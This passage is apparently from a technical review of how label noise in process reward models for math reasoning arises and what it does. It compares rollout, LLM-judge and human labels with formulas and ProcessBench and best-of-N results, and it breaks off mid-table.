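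The filter can't fix some of the remaining errors. It can't correct the label of a correct step from which every rollout failed, and it may miss a completer that uses the right factors without mentioning the earlier claim. It also can't catch a wrong step that doesn't affect the answer, because rollouts can reach the right answer without correcting it.

### When a weak and a strong completer agree

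Another way to find bad labels is to compare completers of different strengths. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about reward models for problems with images, tested this idea on 50 random problems from PRM800K. It used hard labels from eight rollouts per step and kept only those that two completers agreed on.

The main example is a problem about two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this step and ends up with fractions. A strong one finds that the numbers being squared would not be whole, tries 19 × 7 instead, and reaches the right answer, 205. The two completers give the step different labels, so the filter drops it.

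Individually, the two weak completers matched the human labels on 78.2% and 80.1% of steps, and the two strong ones on 83.4% and 84.7%. The table shows accuracy on the steps where a pair agreed. The share of steps kept is calculated:

| Pair | Accuracy | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and weak (Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B) | 82.3% | 90% |
| Strong and strong (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B) | 85.6% | 96% |
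| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 94.1% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B | 93.8% | 72% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 95.2% | 70% |
| Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-70B | 94.7% | 72% |

The calculation works because a step label has only two values, so whenever two completers disagree, exactly one of them matches the human label. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and the accuracy where they agree is r, the share of steps kept is

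k = (a₁ + a₂ − 1) / (2r − 1).

For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, this is 0.616/0.882, or about 70%. The gain in accuracy therefore costs about three steps in ten.

Weak and strong completers seem to make almost unrelated mistakes. If Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B erred independently, the labels they agree on would be right 94.7% of the time, and the measured figure is 94.1%. For the two weak models, independent errors would give 93.5%, but the measured figure is only 82.3%, so they must often fail on the same steps. Both results fit the idea that weak completers mostly reject correct steps and strong ones mostly accept wrong steps. Adding more completers brought no significant improvement.

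The dropped steps are mostly ones where the strong completer succeeds and the weak one fails, such as correct steps in hard problems and mistakes that take some skill to repair. A PRM that uses only the remaining labels would be trained on fewer of these cases. The test was also small, and the paper gives neither the number of steps nor the share that people had marked wrong.

### How much comes from too few rollouts

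With only eight rollouts per step, chance affects the result. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, analyze this as a binomial experiment. If the completer's true success rate from a step is V, the share of N rollouts that succeed has mean V and variance

V(1 − V) / N.

With V = 0.5 and N = 8 rollouts, the standard deviation is about 0.18, so soft labels of 0.3 and 0.7 could both easily occur by chance. Halving the standard deviation requires four times as many rollouts. The paper also proves that no other unbiased estimate based on the same N results has a lower variance.

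Improving the estimate of a step's success rate takes extra information, and rollouts from the next step can provide some. A step's success rate is the average of the success rates after every next step the completer might write, weighted by how likely each one is. The paper combines the estimates from the current and next steps, with weights that depend on their estimated variances. In a simulation, this reduced the variance about as much as going from eight rollouts to ten. The method assumes that the completer also wrote the next step, which isn't true of PRM800K, where GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

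Sampling error can't explain most of the disagreement with human labels. The estimate is unbiased for the completer's success rate, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. Chance does matter for hard labels when the success rate is low, because a step labeled 1 on the basis of a single success could easily have been labeled 0 in another run.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* that these low-scoring positives are the least reliable labels. They treat each step's success rate as a random quantity and ask how likely it is to be below some cutoff after k of N rollouts have succeeded. For example, if all success rates are equally likely beforehand, N is 16 and the cutoff is 20%, that probability is 88% after one success, 24% after four and below 1% after eight.

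However, that result is about success rates, and the main evidence that these labels are also mathematically worse comes from training. Li and colleagues compared two quarters of a dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with images. One quarter had the lowest average rollout scores. The other had higher scores and was weighted toward solutions with both positive and negative steps. The shares of steps labeled wrong were similar, at 12.6% and 11.0%. Models trained on the two quarters differed only slightly on a human-labeled benchmark, scoring 64.2 and 64.7.

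Another result from the same paper suggests that many low-scoring positives are correct. Requiring more than one success in 16 for a positive label lowered one model's score from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring more than two lowered it to 63.0. If most of the relabeled steps had been wrong, the change should have helped. Li and colleagues suggest that low scores can come from either lucky recoveries after wrong steps or correct steps in hard problems. Zhang and colleagues' finding that accepting any success worked best also supports checking low-scoring labels rather than reversing them.

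### Why the rates differ so much

Two teams used steps from PRM800K and got very different results. The mix of correct and wrong steps could explain much of the gap. About half of the steps in Xie and colleagues' test were wrong, while Wang and colleagues count 12% of PRM800K's labels as negative, 12% as neutral and 76% as positive. The dataset's overall share of negative labels is closer to 27%, so Wang and colleagues may have counted only the main solutions and not the alternative steps.

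Take the calculated rates for the 7-billion-parameter general model, which labels 80% of correct steps correct and 42% of wrong steps wrong. Its accuracy is 61% when half of the steps are wrong. If only 12% were wrong, the same model would score

0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.42 ≈ 75%.

Math-1.5B's accuracy would instead fall from 65.5% to about 55%, because it rejects so many correct steps. The mix of correct and incorrect steps can therefore change which completer has the highest accuracy, so accuracy alone is a poor way to compare completers.

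It also affects how to judge a given accuracy. If the 50 *Athena* problems had the same mix as Wang and colleagues' overall count, and neutral steps counted as correct, a program that accepted every step would score 88%, higher than any of the four completers scored alone. Math-Shepherd's 86% may also be no better than the score from accepting every step.

Problem difficulty also matters. Math-Shepherd's check used only grade-school problems. PRM800K uses competition problems, and 2,000 of the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions are for olympiad-level problems. The wrong steps in PRM800K are probably also harder to classify, because Lightman and colleagues mostly collected solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly despite their wrong answers.

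Completers differ in training and ability as well as size. Math-Shepherd found that labels became much less accurate when the completer had not seen the questions in training. Models released since 2024 are better than LLaMA2-70B at repairing mistakes, so they more often reach the right answer from a wrong step, which is then labelled correct. These extra false positives may be why the larger Qwen models had no clear advantage.

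The ProcessBench figures are also percentages of solutions, not steps. If a labeled error position is off by one step, only one step label is wrong. In six-step solutions, a noise ratio of 52% could therefore mean that as few as 9% of the step labels are wrong, though larger position errors would raise that figure.

### When the human labels are also wrong

All of these comparisons treat the human label as the truth. Suppose instead that a share e of the human labels is wrong, and that these mistakes are independent of whether the automatic label is right. An automatic label then matches the human one if both are right or both are wrong. If A is the true accuracy of the automatic labels, the measured agreement M is

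M = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e,

so

A = (M − e) / (1 − 2e).

If the measured accuracy M is 65% and the human error rate e is 5%, the true accuracy of the automatic labels is 0.60/0.90, or about 66.7%. The human errors lower the measured accuracy by less than two points because some of them match mistakes in the automatic labels. If e were 10% and M stayed the same, the true accuracy would be 68.8%.

Human errors could have a larger effect if they aren't independent. The true accuracy would be 70% if the 5% of human labels that are wrong all fell on steps that the rollouts had labeled correctly, and 60% if they all fell on steps that the rollouts had also labeled wrong. Both cases are plausible. A tired labeler who marks only the last step of a wrong solution will disagree with rollouts that found the real error earlier. Both the labeler and the rollouts may miss a subtle mistake that doesn't change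 the answer.

Human error is unlikely to explain the gap between the 65% agreement measured on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's 86%. If the automatic labels on PRM800K were 86% accurate and human errors were independent of automatic ones, about 29% of the human labels would have to be wrong to lower the agreement to 65%.

When the labels mark the position of the first error, an automatic label and a human label that are both wrong will rarely match, because there are several wrong positions. The true accuracy of the automatic labels is therefore roughly M/(1 − e), where M is their match rate with the human labels and e is the fraction of human labels that are wrong. If 5% of the ProcessBench labels were wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's match rate of 48.2% would imply a true accuracy of about 51%.

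The correction matters more when agreement is high. If 5% of human labels were wrong, even perfect automatic labels would match only 95% of them. In the *Athena* test, the best pair of completers matched 95.2% of human labels on the steps where the two agreed, so under the independence assumption, at most 4.8% of those human labels can be wrong. This is one of the few hints about PRM800K's error rate, but it comes from only 50 problems and leaves out the three in ten steps where the completers disagreed, which are probably harder for people to label too.

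## One model trained on four kinds of labels: the Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared four label sets by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each: Math-Shepherd, PRM800K, and two automatically labeled sets of their own. The model trained on PRM800K was the best at finding errors, despite having the least data, but only third at picking solutions with correct answers. The first result is much more reliable than the second. Neither shows how much label accuracy mattered, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

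### The four training sets

The team replaced the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a small network that scores steps, then trained a separate copy on each of these:

- Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions with their rollout labels
- 860,000 new solutions with the team's own Monte Carlo labels
- the same 860,000 solutions with labels from an LLM judge
- 264,000 samples from PRM800K, after removing overlap with the test data

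For the second set, Qwen2-Math models wrote the solutions and the newer Qwen2.5-Math models served as completers. The team ran eight rollouts per step, used hard labels, and deleted everything after the first step labeled 0. They gave the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and instructed it to check each paragraph in turn and stop at the first error.

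PRM800K has only about 100,000 solutions, so many of the 264,000 samples presumably share their opening with other samples and then give an alternative version of a step.

The team tested each model on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection. For best-of-8, they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to every problem in seven test sets, then selected the solution whose PRM step scores had the highest product.

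| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Team's Monte Carlo labels | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

None of the four reward models beat majority voting, which needs no reward model. Majority voting picks the most common of the eight answers to each problem, and it was right 66.2% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached only 74.7%, because the remaining problems had no correct solution among the eight.

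### Two opposite failures

The ProcessBench averages combine quite different behavior. Each cell below gives the two accuracies behind an F1 score, first for solutions with an error and then for error-free ones:

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
| Team's Monte Carlo labels | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
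| LLM judge | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd model located only 4.0% of the errors, or about 30 of 759, while accepting 95.0% of the correct solutions. It seems to accept nearly every solution on hard problems.

The model trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels has the opposite problem. It rejected more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and still found few of the errors. Rollout labels often mark correct steps as wrong on hard problems, so the model may have learned to score any step low when the problem looks hard. Math-Shepherd has only grade-school and MATH problems, so the model trained on it had less chance to learn this.

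The labels are only part of the explanation, though. Math-Shepherd's own released PRM located 14.2% of the Omni-MATH errors and passed 73.0% of the correct solutions, so it is much less lenient than the model the Qwen team trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

The model trained on PRM800K did best on the harder sets, including both olympiad-level ones, even though PRM800K's problems all come from MATH. On GSM8K, the model trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1, at 74.0 compared with 68.2 for PRM800K. Such rollout-based labels should work best on these easier problems.

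The gap is especially large for the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd located an average of 3.8% of these errors, compared with 22.2% when trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels, 26.2% on the judge labels and 38.2% on PRM800K. These averages give the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The gap remains large if every solution counts equally, with 3.6% for Math-Shepherd and 33.4% for PRM800K.

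The Math-Shepherd model probably saw few such errors in training, because rollouts rarely expose them.

### Why best-of-8 gives a different ranking

Best-of-8 scoring doesn't reward a PRM for rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues had people check a random sample of solutions with correct final answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that wrote the best-of-8 candidates. They found wrong steps in 5.1% of the solutions for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH.

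A formula from Agrawal and colleagues helps to show what this costs. Suppose a reward model simply accepts or rejects each solution, and best-of-N picks an accepted one at random. Let p be the share of solutions with right answers, α the share of wrong-answer solutions the model accepts, and β the share of right-answer solutions it rejects. The model then accepts a share

q = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β)

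of all solutions. As long as it accepts at least one of the N, the chance that the chosen answer is right is

p(1 − β) / q.

Suppose 60% of sampled solutions reach the right answer (p = 0.6) and a model accepts 40% of those that don't (α = 0.4). If it accepts every right-answer solution, its best-of-N pick has the right answer 79% of the time. If it rejects the 27% of right-answer solutions that contain wrong steps, as a perfect error finder would on OlympiadBench, it is better at finding errors, but its pick has the right answer only 73% of the time.

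How much rejecting right-answer solutions lowers the score depends on α. If the model also rejects every wrong-answer solution, the score barely drops, because with eight candidates there is nearly always another right answer to choose. The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, so it illustrates the effect but can't predict actual scores.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* found a similar conflict in the same 521 ProcessBench solutions. Lee and colleagues scored reward models by whether they correctly predicted that the final answer was right. PRMs did particularly badly, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones, while outcome reward models improved with size. A PRM that gets better at detecting wrong steps will score worse on this test.

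Best-of-8 is also a weak test of error finding. The four models were within 0.1 points of each other on GSM8K, where the maximum possible score was 98.1%. The model trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on PRM800K by an average of 1.0 point, but most of that lead comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 college-level science and math problems. The difference there is 4.8 points, or 13 problems. Without that set, the average lead would be under 0.4 points.

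The team's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model and its final PRM, which is the same size, are an even clearer example. Their best-of-8 accuracies were 68.9% and 69.3%, but their ProcessBench F1 scores were 38.9 and 78.3. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), which compared other kinds of reward models, also calls ProcessBench "the more revealing test".

The best-of-8 ranking even depends on how the step scores are combined:

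| Training labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Team's Monte Carlo labels | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LLM judge | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| PRM800K | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

PRM800K ties for first when solutions are ranked by their minimum step score and comes last when they are ranked by their final step score. The Monte Carlo labels show the reverse pattern, and with the final score they beat majority voting. Zhang and colleagues expected this, but it doesn't hold for every model trained on rollouts. Math-Shepherd's released PRM did slightly better with the minimum score (64.5%) than with the final score (64.1%).

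The ranking also changed with a larger N. With 64 candidates per problem and six test sets, the PRM800K model was slightly ahead of the Math-Shepherd one, 55.2% to 54.9%. So these results don't show that human labels are worse for choosing answers.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that many PRMs have drifted toward judging outcomes. They counted how often a solution's lowest score fell on its final step, which usually states the answer. The rate was above 40% for several public PRMs, including 44.5% for Math-Shepherd's own, but only 9.8% for the team's model trained on Math-Shepherd and 26.8% for the one trained on PRM800K. If outcome-based labels caused the drift, the team's Math-Shepherd model should have had the higher rate of the two.

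### Consensus filtering

The team labeled the same 860,000 solutions with both the judge and the rollouts, so it could compare the labels. *Consensus filtering* keeps a solution in the training set only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both find no error. This kept about 350,000 solutions, roughly 40%.

The cosine solution from ProcessBench, for example, is kept if the judge and the rollouts both mark step 3. But if one rollout happens to recover from the false identity and the first 0 falls on step 4, the two methods disagree and the whole solution is discarded, including the correct labels on steps 1 and 2.

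Training on the filtered set gave an F1 of 46.3, compared with 40.1 for all the Monte Carlo labels and 46.5 for all the judge labels. The filtered set nearly matched the full set of judge labels with 40% of the training data, but filtering didn't save any labeling work, since the team had to run both methods on every solution first.

Filtering had a much larger effect in a second experiment. The team started with 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million, and F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels. Before filtering, the 3 million solutions had been no better than the 860,000, which suggests that adding more noisy rollout labels had stopped helping.

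It isn't clear why filtering gained 26 points here and only 6 in the smaller experiment. The filtered set was about four times as large, and the team may have used a different mix of solutions. The paper also has no result for judge labels alone on the 3 million solutions, so we can't tell whether adding rollouts improved on the judge's labels at that scale.

Zhang and colleagues didn't check the surviving labels against human labels, but ProcessBench allows a rough estimate of their accuracy. According to the published ProcessBench scores, the judge matches the experts' label on about 60% of solutions. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B apparently matched it on about 48%. If the two methods' errors were independent, both would be right on 0.60 × 0.48 ≈ 29% of solutions. If the filter keeps 40%, about 72% of the surviving labels would be right. The share would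 be higher if both methods tend to succeed on the same easy solutions, which is likely. It could also differ because the training solutions aren't the ones in ProcessBench.

The filter removes some kinds of error better than others. When a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, rollouts will usually not flag the step. If the judge marks the step wrong, the methods disagree and the filter drops the solution. If the judge doesn't flag it either, the solution stays in the data with a false positive label. The filtered data should therefore contain very few solutions with a right answer and a step marked wrong.

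Even so, the team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with the same filter, located an average of 53.9% of the errors in such solutions, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. The released PRM presumably learned to recognize them from similar errors in wrong-answer solutions. A filter that compares two completers, like the one Wang and colleagues tested in *Athena*, can't remove these false positives as easily, because both completers can reach the right answer without correcting the step.

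The released model had an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, 7 points above the model from the 1.5-million-solution experiment. The published descriptions of the two models don't explain the gap. In best-of-8, the released model beat majority voting by 1.4 points on solutions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On solutions from the 72-billion-parameter version, it scored 69.9%, slightly below majority voting's 70.2%.

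### Cutoffs and soft labels

Zhang and colleagues also used the unfiltered 3 million solutions to test how many of the eight rollouts should succeed before a step counts as correct:

| Successes required | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 65.5% |
| 2 | 40.2 | 65.3% |
| 3 | 39.0 | 65.0% |
| 4 | 37.9 | 64.8% |
| 5 | 36.6 | 64.9% |
| 6 | 35.6 | 64.5% |
| 7 | 33.6 | 64.6% |
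| 8 | 29.5 | 64.4% |

Requiring two successful rollouts worked as well on ProcessBench as requiring one, the cutoff the team recommends, and the best-of-8 difference is tiny. The evidence that strict cutoffs do harm is stronger. A cutoff of eight rejects every correct step from which even one rollout fails.

*GenPRM* (2025) accepts the case for hard labels but reports that many steps with at least one successful rollout are still wrong. It therefore divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison, between the rate after a step and the rate from the problem alone. The Qwen team tested only fixed cutoffs, so their results don't count against this approach. They also ran the test before filtering, and the best cutoff could be different for filtered data.

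Soft and hard labels gave the same F1 of 40.2 on the full 3 million solutions. After filtering, F1 was 66.5 with hard labels and 49.3 with soft labels. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% with hard labels and stayed at 65.4% with soft labels.

The team argues that noise had hidden the difference. Once the judge has confirmed that a step is correct, its hard label is 1, but its soft label may still be 0.25 because the problem is difficult. Training on 0.25 teaches the model to doubt a correct step. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the team used cross-entropy loss for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

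Some later work favors soft labels, but in different settings. *MM-PRM* uses them for problems with images. It argues that a low success rate may reflect an ambiguous or visually complex problem, in which case a hard cutoff would mislabel a sound step. Its labels come from rollouts without a judge filter, a setting where the Qwen team found little difference between soft and hard labels. In *AURORA* (2025), an LLM judge labels each solution under several prompts. Averaging the judge's verdicts into a soft label was more accurate than taking a majority vote. Unlike a soft label based on rollouts, this one measures the judge's uncertainty about the step.

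### How much of the difference comes from the labels?

Only the judge labels and the team's own Monte Carlo labels cover the same solutions, so the difference between their scores (46.5 and 40.1) is good evidence that this judge's labels were more useful for finding errors than these completers' labels. A different judge or completer could change the gap.

PRM800K's 10-point lead over the judge labels is harder to interpret. A model might learn more from PRM800K's deliberately convincing wrong solutions than from ordinary mistakes, even if the labels were equally accurate. But several other differences should have favored the team's own data. It had more than three times as many samples and covered more problems. Its solutions were also written by Qwen models, which wrote many of the solutions in ProcessBench.

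ProcessBench also favors PRM800K in one respect, because people looked for the first wrong step in both datasets. Best-of-8 similarly favors rollout labels, because both depend on the final answer. A fairer test of label quality would use the judge and the rollouts to label PRM800K's solutions, then train one model on each set of labels. Researchers have compared such labels with the human ones, but nobody seems to have published this training comparison.

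Another concern is that Qwen models wrote, completed and judged the solutions, and the PRM started from a Qwen model. Models with similar training are likely to share some mistakes, and consensus filtering can't remove an error that both the judge and the completer make. A judge from another developer would provide a more independent check.

The filter might also keep mostly easy solutions, because the two methods will agree more often on obvious errors. Zhang and colleagues don't report how difficulty changed, but the models they trained on filtered data did well on olympiad-level problems, so any such bias can't have been severe. Lee and colleagues measured solution length, which is only a rough guide to difficulty, for a related filter that kept a judge's written analysis only if its verdicts matched the existing step labels. Across 14 subjects, from law to physics, the filter removed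 many long solutions, and the distance between the solution lengths in the training and test data rose from 0.2 to 3.1. In mathematics that distance fell from 2.8 to 1.6, so the filter made the training data more like the test data in length.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applied consensus filtering to software testing, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on every step. This left 23,100 of 55,200 solutions, or 42%, almost the same share as in the Qwen team's first experiment. Solutions averaged three steps, so if disagreements were independent, the two methods agreed on roughly three-quarters of steps. The share of steps labeled correct was 53.9% after filtering, close to the rollouts' 55.9% and the judge's 53.0%, so the filter doesn't seem to have favored either label in this study.

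### Later results with better judges and cleaner rollouts

Other teams have closely reproduced the PRM800K score. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained their own version and got an F1 of 56.0, against the Qwen team's 56.5. They also list another group's PRM, trained on PRM800K in two stages, at 57.5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got a much higher 83.0 from a smaller model trained on PRM800K, which suggests that the choice of model and training method can matter more than the gaps between these four label sets.

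*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also found rollout labels to be weak. On ProcessBench, the scores from a PRM trained on them barely separated correct steps from wrong ones. The test counted every step after the first error as wrong, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear, but another automatic method did better under the same rule.

The ranking of human labels above judge labels hasn't held up. Duan and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, label 100,000 solutions and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The trained model reached an F1 of 67.3, about 11 points above the PRM800K models. The main difference from the Qwen team's experiment is probably the judge. QwQ-32B itself scores 81.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

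From a pool of more than a million solutions, Duan and colleagues then selected the 563,000 on which their PRM's predictions were least certain and had QwQ-32B label them. Further training raised the F1 to 75.0, slightly above the Qwen team's released model, at an estimated 6% of that model's annotation cost. Duan and colleagues describe the *AURORA* model, which scored 74.3, as also relying only on judge labels. Rollouts may therefore be unnecessary if the judge is strong enough.

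*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) objects that training on a stronger model's labels merely distills that model's abilities. Duan and colleagues' results fit this, since their PRM scored below its judge. The Qwen team's results fit it less well. The model trained on judge labels alone scored 46.5, below the judge's 61.2, but the models trained on filtered labels scored 66.5 and 73.5. Keeping only the labels that agreed with the rollouts seems to have removed enough of the judge's mistakes for a much smaller model to outscore the judge, though more training data may also have helped.

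Ding and colleagues also report a result that favors rollouts without any judge. Their denoising method, SCAN, raised F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, and their PRM, trained on 197,000 solutions, beat one trained on PRM800K on both ProcessBench and best-of-8. They also rescored several public PRMs on the same set of best-of-8 solutions. The Qwen team's released model got 70.1% across four test sets, compared with 68.7% for majority voting, which independently confirms its small advantage on solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model.

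## What mislabeled steps do to a process reward model

Random label errors mostly push a PRM's scores for correct and wrong steps closer together, and a different cutoff or more data can recover much of the lost performance. Systematic errors do more harm because the PRM learns to repeat them. Cleaning rollout labels has raised ProcessBench F1 by 8 points in one experiment and 27 in another, but the resulting PRMs still reject many correct solutions to hard problems. The risk is probably greatest in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates.

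### How label errors shift the scores

Let a be the rate at which correct steps are labeled wrong, b the rate at which wrong steps are labeled correct, and p the true probability that a step is correct. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the PRM's score equals the share of similar steps labeled "correct". A step can get that label because it is correct and the labeler was right, with probability p(1 − a), or because it is wrong and the labeler missed the error, with probability (1 − p)b. A well-trained PRM therefore learns

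score = b + (1 − a − b) · p.

| True chance the step is correct | Score, clean labels | Score, a = b = 0.2 | Score, a = 0.05 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the last column, a step that is certainly wrong scores 0.5. A PRM that flags only steps scoring below 0.5 would flag nothing, though it would still rank steps in the right order.

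Moving the cutoff to (1 − a + b)/2, the score of a step with p = 0.5, fixes this. With that cutoff, which is 0.725 here, the PRM makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels. A small set of expert-labeled steps would be enough to find a good cutoff. Lightman and colleagues' 20% cutoff for "negative" was a similar adjustment. If the two error rates are equal and below 50%, the cutoff can stay at 0.5.

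Random errors also make training less efficient. Li and colleagues analyzed the case where every label has the same probability η of being flipped. The average squared size of the update from one training step is then proportional to

(1 − 4η) · p(1 − p) + η,

compared with p(1 − p) for clean labels. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the two terms are 0.15 and 0.10, so two-fifths of the total comes from a term that has nothing to do with the step. The researchers use this result to explain why extra data helped so little in their experiments on problems with images. Two models trained on a random quarter of 565,000 solutions scored 63.4 and 64.4 on a human-labeled benchmark, compared with 65.1 and 65.6 when trained on all of them.

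A PRM can also memorize individual wrong labels. Ding and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data because further passes led to rapid overfitting, which was faster with automatic labels than with human ones.

### When no cutoff works

A single cutoff works only if a and b are about the same for every step, which isn't true of rollout labels. Suppose the completer recovers from a wrong step in an easy problem 20% of the time. With eight rollouts, that wrong step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If the completer succeeds from a correct step in a hard problem only 10% of the time, that correct step gets a 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

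A PRM that can tell easy problems from hard ones will learn to score the wrong step in the easy problem at 0.83 and the correct step in the hard one at 0.57. Any cutoff that rejects the wrong step also rejects the correct one. Separate cutoffs for each problem would help, but setting them requires knowing both error rates for each problem, and these change with the completer.

Best-of-N avoids part of this difficulty because it compares solutions to the same problem. If a and b are constant within a problem, the steps are still ranked correctly. But multiplying the step scores can still rank a flawed solution above a correct one. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, a correct step scores 0.95 and a wrong step scores 0.5. A ten-step solution with one wrong step then scores 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.32, while a flawless 23-step solution scores about 0.31. Ranking these solutions by their lowest step score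 would select the flawless one.

The error rate can also vary between steps of the same problem. In the polynomial example, almost every rollout from the false claim about the fourth root succeeds, so b is close to 1 for that kind of step. A PRM trained on such labels learns to score the claim as correct, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident.

### Deliberately wrong labels

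One experiment comes close to injecting a known amount of noise into step labels. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, trained PRMs on 40,000 solutions to MATH problems. They labeled every step of the solutions with right answers as correct and tried three ways of placing the error in the others:

| Placement of the error | ProcessBench F1 |
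|---|---|
| First error, found by binary search with rollouts | 40.7 |
| Error where the solver's uncertainty jumped most, confirmed by rollouts | 40.3 |
| Random step | 23.5 |

Han and colleagues don't report how many labels were wrong after random placement, but we can estimate it. They label every step before the chosen error as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. If the true first errors are spread evenly over the solution, a random position is off by a third of the solution's length on average. About a third of the step labels in these solutions would then be wrong, which would be enough to lower F1 by 17 points.

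The uncertainty method can skip the first error and mark a later one, yet its F1 was almost as high as the binary search's. This suggests that placing a moderate number of error labels too late does little harm, but the researchers don't say how often the two methods disagreed.

In best-of-N, the PRM trained on random positions was the worst of those tested but still had some value. Han and colleagues attribute that value to the solutions with right answers, whose labels were unaffected. The PRM learns from them what a successful solution looks like, and best-of-N mostly requires recognizing one.

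### Cleaning up rollout labels

SCAN, the denoising method from Ding and colleagues, drops problems that the completer seldom solves and softens the labels within two steps of the predicted error. It runs rollouts only for solutions with wrong answers. Solutions with right answers go into the training set with every step labeled correct.

The effect of denoising is better measured by comparing two PRMs, each trained on 100,000 solutions with labels that combined rollouts with judgments from QwQ-32B. F1 was 52.5 without denoising and 60.8 with it. The reported rise from 19.9 to 59.1 doesn't measure this effect, because 19.9 is the score of the base model prompted as a judge, before any PRM training.

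The SCAN model's 59.1 is slightly higher than the 56.5 of the Qwen team's PRM800K model, but the whole lead comes from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN model accepted 47.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM800K model. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that SCAN also can't detect wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

Adding synthetic problems from another collection made the PRM significantly worse. The researchers suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

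Bin Xie and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tested two label repairs in sequence on 128,000 solutions with hard labels from eight rollouts per step. First, they had an LLM judge discount rollouts that succeeded only by correcting the step under test. They then used the PRM to revise its own training labels. After each round of training, the PRM scored every step, and if the score differed from the label by more than a cutoff, the score replaced the label. They did this three times, with cutoffs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

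| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH errors located | Correct Omni-MATH solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rollout labels | 30.4 | 12.9% | 54.6% |
| After discounting self-corrected rollouts | 44.3 | 20.8% | 55.7% |
| After relabeling | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |

The middle F1 should probably be about 47, judging by the accuracies published with it, but this doesn't change the overall result. The repairs helped the PRM find far more errors. They were less effective at stopping it from rejecting correct solutions to hard problems, and it still rejected 38% of correct solutions on Omni-MATH.

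The scores on single steps show the same improvement. In the problem about the prime factors of 10,101, the PRM trained on raw labels gave a score of 0.89 to the false claim that 481 is prime. The score fell to 0.43 with training on the judge's corrected labels and to 0.36 with training on the relabeled data.

### When a model relabels its own data

Relabeling can also confirm the model's mistakes. Take a kind of wrong step that the PRM can't tell apart from others of its kind, so that it gives them all the same score. The table shows what one round does with δ = 0.3:

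| Share of these wrong steps labeled correct | PRM's score | Average label after one round |
|---|---|---|
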